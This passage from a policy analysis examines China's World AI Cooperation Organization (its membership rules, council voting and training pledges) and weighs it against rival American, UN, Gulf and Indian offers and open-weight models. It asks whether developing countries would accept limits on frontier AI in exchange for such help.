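Xinhua reported in July, citing unnamed officials, that WAICO's first priority would be capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. WAICO would also match countries that need AI products with countries that can supply them, and the suppliers will presumably often be Chinese companies. According to the report, joining would not affect governments' cooperation with anyone else or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. The wording allows for necessary constraints, though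 the report doesn't mention any.

The founding agreement does not set a limit either, judging by the article-by-article account in Magliveras (2026). Any state may apply, and there are no membership criteria. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, but the governing council has yet to set the amounts. They can leave with a year's notice.

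Each member has a vote on the council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision. Magliveras describes no veto for China. He worries about the early period, when there might be only three members. Two of them could hold a valid meeting and, if they agreed, set the dues and the rules of procedure before most of the signatories had ratified.

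Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt legally binding principles without a separate treaty. It could conceivably cap training compute this way, but the council would be imposing the cap on governments that joined after hearing they would face no such burden. The IAEA's donors have the same difficulty when they try to link technical cooperation to wider inspections.

### Places, money and chips

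In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and access to a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

Shared equally among 134 developing countries, the 5,000 places come to only about 37 each, or seven or eight a year. At its 2010 rate, the IAEA would arrange 5,000 fellowships and scientific visits in under three years. Some of the Chinese places may be for seminars that last only a few days. Xi did not promise any chips, and he did not reserve the places for WAICO's members, so a government can send its officials to Shanghai without joining.

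The American offer is commercial. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with support from federal lenders. Buyers must comply with American export controls, which restrict who may use the chips, but they do not have to cap their training runs. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI.

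At the same summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund for AI with a target of $3 billion, about three times the ozone fund's record three-year budget. But contributions to the AI fund would be voluntary, so a finance ministry could not rely on them when planning. The members of the ozone treaty, by contrast, agree on a sum and divide it among the donors.

A smaller UN-linked scheme connects national training and research centres. Digital Watch's account of a session at the Indian summit, *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, reports that Saudi Arabia and Kenya had pushed for the network and that 14 countries had nominated institutions. Eight of those countries also appear on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

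The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025. Saudi Arabia hosts the Digital Cooperation Organization, which promotes the digital economy in general. Its council approved the candidacy of eight more countries in August 2026, according to RNA News' *Eight Countries to Join the Digital Cooperation Organization in Landmark Expansion* (2026). India hosted the February summit but puts most of its effort into supplying itself. Its government rents chips to Indian researchers and start-ups at a subsidised rate of about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour.

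| Offer | Main benefit | Compute | Limits on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Training, joint research, introductions to suppliers | No guaranteed amount | None |
| China's own pledge | 5,000 training places over five years | None | None |
| Proposed UN fund | $3 billion target | Could pay for some | None proposed |
| Emirati plan for Africa | $1 billion for projects | Could pay for some | None |
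| American export programme | Chips, data centres and models as a package | For sale | None, though export controls apply |

### Competing with free offers

An offer without conditions improves what a state can get without joining the institution, and so lowers E. WAICO could be the kind of rival supplier that kept the hypothetical middle power from joining even when delivery was certain.

The state with no frontier programme is much less sensitive to competition. It valued the institution at 10 and would lose only 1 by accepting limits. If a rival supplied nine-tenths of the same benefits free, then with an even chance of delivery the state would still come out 2 ahead and sign. Free offers therefore do the most damage to a bargain with the potential hosts, whose limits would matter more.

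A government can accept help from more than one donor. Kenya belongs to WAICO, helped start the UN network and can also buy American technology. Fortune (2026) reports that observers see WAICO as China's response to the United States. As long as the two countries compete for partners, either would lose some by adding a demanding condition, much as Western reactor suppliers lost Egypt to Russia when they asked for wider inspections.

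Washington and Beijing could solve the problem by attaching the same condition to all their help. The Gulf states would need to do the same, or at least not help countries that refuse the condition. This would require close coordination between governments that have so far agreed on little more than talks. It would also turn help that poorer countries now receive freely into a reward for meeting the condition, and the G-77 and China group has objected to any such change in nuclear assistance.

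### What a government can download

A government can already get a capable AI model without a donor's help. DeepSeek-V3 is free to download, and Chinese developers have published stronger models since. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports a promise at the July conference that China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world. DeepSeek-V3's training exceeded the cap in the draft superintelligence treaty, so a joint laboratory that obeyed the cap would need considerably better algorithms or data before its models gave states a reason to join.

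Most governments can afford to run a model of this size. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a ministry would need at least nine. Nine chips cost roughly $280,000 in 2025, and the ministry could rent them instead.

The compute needed to train a model to a given standard also keeps falling, so an institution would have to keep improving its offer to stay as attractive to member states as it was when they joined.

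Nobody can take back a downloaded model, which is a clear advantage over an account at a shared institution. But the download gives a government no claim on the next version. The developer might stop publishing its models, or its home government might forbid it to. China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempted technology that was already public, which protects existing downloads but offers little assurance about future ones. A cautious government might therefore value a guarantee of continued access more than the access itself.

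The best chips, experienced engineers and good data in smaller languages remain scarce. Access to the strongest closed models is also scarce when their owners or the American government restrict it.

### What the UN's scientific panel advises

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to advise governments without recommending policies. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and a brief on capacity building that November.

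Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the brief, according to which countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and the right choice depends on the problem, their resources and national priorities. The panel considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models still uncertain. It found that developers can build useful language models at modest cost from an open model, rented compute and carefully selected local data.

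According to the panel, local data has the highest reuse value but receives the least investment. A ministry that has assembled good medical records or farming advice in a local language can use them again with each new model.

The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that AI tools for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Many systems perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and in some of them users can more easily bypass a model's safety protections. The panel recommends writing test questions with native speakers so that a country can check a system before relying on it. It cautions against judging capacity by the number of chips, models or trainees, since a country also needs institutions that can evaluate and govern what it buys.

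If governments believed this advice, K would fall, because a country that can treat patients and advise farmers with smaller models loses less by forgoing frontier ones. But the advice also reduces E, because everything the panel recommends is available to countries that have accepted no limits, and an institution would struggle to withhold much of it. Test questions in a neglected language, for example, are easy to copy. Leading developers also need such questions, because a user anywhere could exploit a weakness in one language to get dangerous answers.

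The advice is most useful to countries that were never going to build frontier AI. A potential host probably cares more about the military uses of frontier models and about falling behind than about hospitals and farms, and a brief on civilian benefits does little to address those first two concerns.

### What recipient governments ask for

More governments ask for skills than for any other kind of AI support. Xi noted in his speech that the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building by consensus, and WAICO's members have accepted capacity building as its leading task. Hardly anyone objects to training, which helps explain why so many joint texts list it first.

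A say in the rules is a close second among recipient governments' requests. At the conference held alongside the signing of WAICO's agreement, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He was speaking for the UN, not for a recipient, but the states that signed the agreement did obtain an equal vote. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a group that includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan, want to coordinate rules and standards while respecting national sovereignty (Geopolitechs, *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*).

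The South Centre, a research body that belongs to developing countries, credits the Indian summit with putting their needs at the centre of the agenda in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). It wants closer links between such summits and the UN, where these countries are the majority. The choice of scientists for the UN's AI panel is also political. Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel must have political legitimacy as well as expertise if governments are to use its findings.

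The third item is compute. Delegates in Shanghai warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Speakers at a session of the Indian summit listed energy, compute, data, talent and responsible AI as the main barriers for developing countries (Digital Watch, 2026, *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*). They came from bodies such as the World Bank and the Gates Foundation, so their list shows what funders and experts think poorer countries need.

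Governments ask for money less often in their joint texts, but in larger amounts. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, twenty times the global target Guterres later announced. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's leaders asked for investment through their group of national banks, and for members to support one another's AI projects voluntarily.

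Local-language data comes last among recipient governments' requests, although the UN panel regards it as the most neglected need. Officials usually raise it as a matter of culture or fairness and seldom request a budget for it. Speakers at the Indian session said that more than 80% of the world's datasets were skewed towards developed countries and less than 2% represented sub-Saharan Africa.

This order is a rough judgement from public statements, which are a poor guide to what a government would accept in a bargain. Guests in Shanghai have reason to praise what their host is offering. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said there that WAICO could become a leading international institution, but he was speaking the day after signing and it may have been a courtesy. Joint texts also favour uncontroversial requests, such as training, over requests that would divide the governments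 involved, such as American chips.

Ministries in the same government also want different things, as China's did over the ozone treaty. A foreign ministry may care most about having a vote and a science ministry about computing time, but usually only the foreign minister gives the government's speech.

Spending is better evidence of what governments want than their stated requests, and it suggests that compute should rank higher for countries that can afford it. India has bought access to tens of thousands of chips for its researchers and companies, and the Gulf states have sought many more. These governments are the closest to being able to host frontier systems. A country with few engineers and an unreliable electricity supply may well be sincere when it says it prefers skills, because chips would be of little use without those skills.

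### Why recipients distrust the offers

American policy has given recipients good reason to worry about dependence. The United States restricts exports of its best chips, and in 2026 it restricted foreign access to advanced American models. It lifted the model restrictions by the summer, but they prompted calls in India for faster work on a national alternative. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in July that countries increasingly need computing infrastructure within their own borders, public or private, to preserve their autonomy.

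This makes the safest kind of compute quota, rented time in another country's data centre, less attractive to recipients. A government that has just seen the United States close and reopen access to its models will object that a supplier can easily withdraw that time, and will ask for hardware in its own country.

Xi appealed to this grievance in Shanghai. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials commonly use about American export controls. He also warned against creating "new historical injustice".

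Chinese help carries a similar risk of dependence. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects, and asks whether members will in practice adopt Chinese standards. A hospital that builds its records around one country's models and cloud services will find it expensive to change later. Members' equal votes on the council offer only limited protection, because members may depend on Chinese companies far more than on any council decision.

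Data is another source of unease. An outside laboratory that helps a country build a dataset in its own language can use the data to improve its commercial products, then sell them to that country. Genetic material in medical research is a discouraging precedent. China has based WAICO in Shanghai and a separate World Data Organization in Beijing, and SESEC describes the two as a pair of hubs. Before sending data to either organization, a cautious government would want to know who could copy it. In official speeches, however, direct accusations of data extraction are rarer than complaints about unequal access.

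The fear that rules will freeze today's inequality is the concern most relevant to limits. Chen quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, who said in Shanghai that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". He thought countries first had to be able to use the technology's opportunities and take part in the AI economy. He no longer speaks for his government, but a serving minister could make the same argument against a cap. A fixed ceiling on training would also bind the United States and China, but they would keep the chips, engineers and companies they already had.

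UN programmes also face suspicion. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the UN's own plans would reinforce the concentration its scientists warn about. A UN institution could therefore still look like a way to make countries customers of a few firms.

### Hosts and national models

Hosts gain most of the prestige in current AI diplomacy. Shanghai's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, called the July conference one of the largest and most influential gatherings in its field and China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 400,000 in-person visits, representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, and a new headquarters for the city. The city government says it wants Shanghai to be an internationally influential centre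 for AI.

Smaller countries can gain some of this prestige too. Barbados co-hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN in November, for far less than a data centre costs. But only one city can have the headquarters, so although the participation test gave P the same value for every member, it would more realistically be large for the host and close to zero for the thirtieth state to sign. The founders of a shared institution could spread the prestige by placing a laboratory or regional centre in each potential host, as China proposes to do with its six regional groups. Dividing the work would make it somewhat less efficient and create several sites to inspect.

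A national model brings a different kind of prestige, because the country can present it as its own achievement. The UN panel supports a modest form of this ambition. It uses the term "sovereign AI" for narrow systems and for open models that a country has adapted to its needs, both of which would normally fit under a cap. If governments were content with such systems, they would lose little prestige by accepting limits. But a government that wants to rival the leading American and Chinese models means something else by the term, and a cap would forbid the kind of model it wants to build.

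### Is training a consolation prize?

Few officials have publicly described AI training as a substitute for compute or power. Neither Tokayev nor Enkhbayar did so in Shanghai, and Enkhbayar said that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with China and others. The closest to such a complaint came from a session in India, where the speakers argued that capacity building must go beyond workshops. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, they wanted shared performance tests, joint purchasing across borders and rules suited to each industry. They asked for more useful help but did not accuse donors of offering training to placate them.

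These governments' silence is not surprising, because nobody has yet asked them to give anything up. A free course becomes a consolation prize when the donor demands something in exchange. Iran called an offer of free reactor fuel in place of enrichment an assault on its dignity. Officials who now welcome 5,000 places in Chinese seminars might react very differently if accepting them meant capping their country's data centres.
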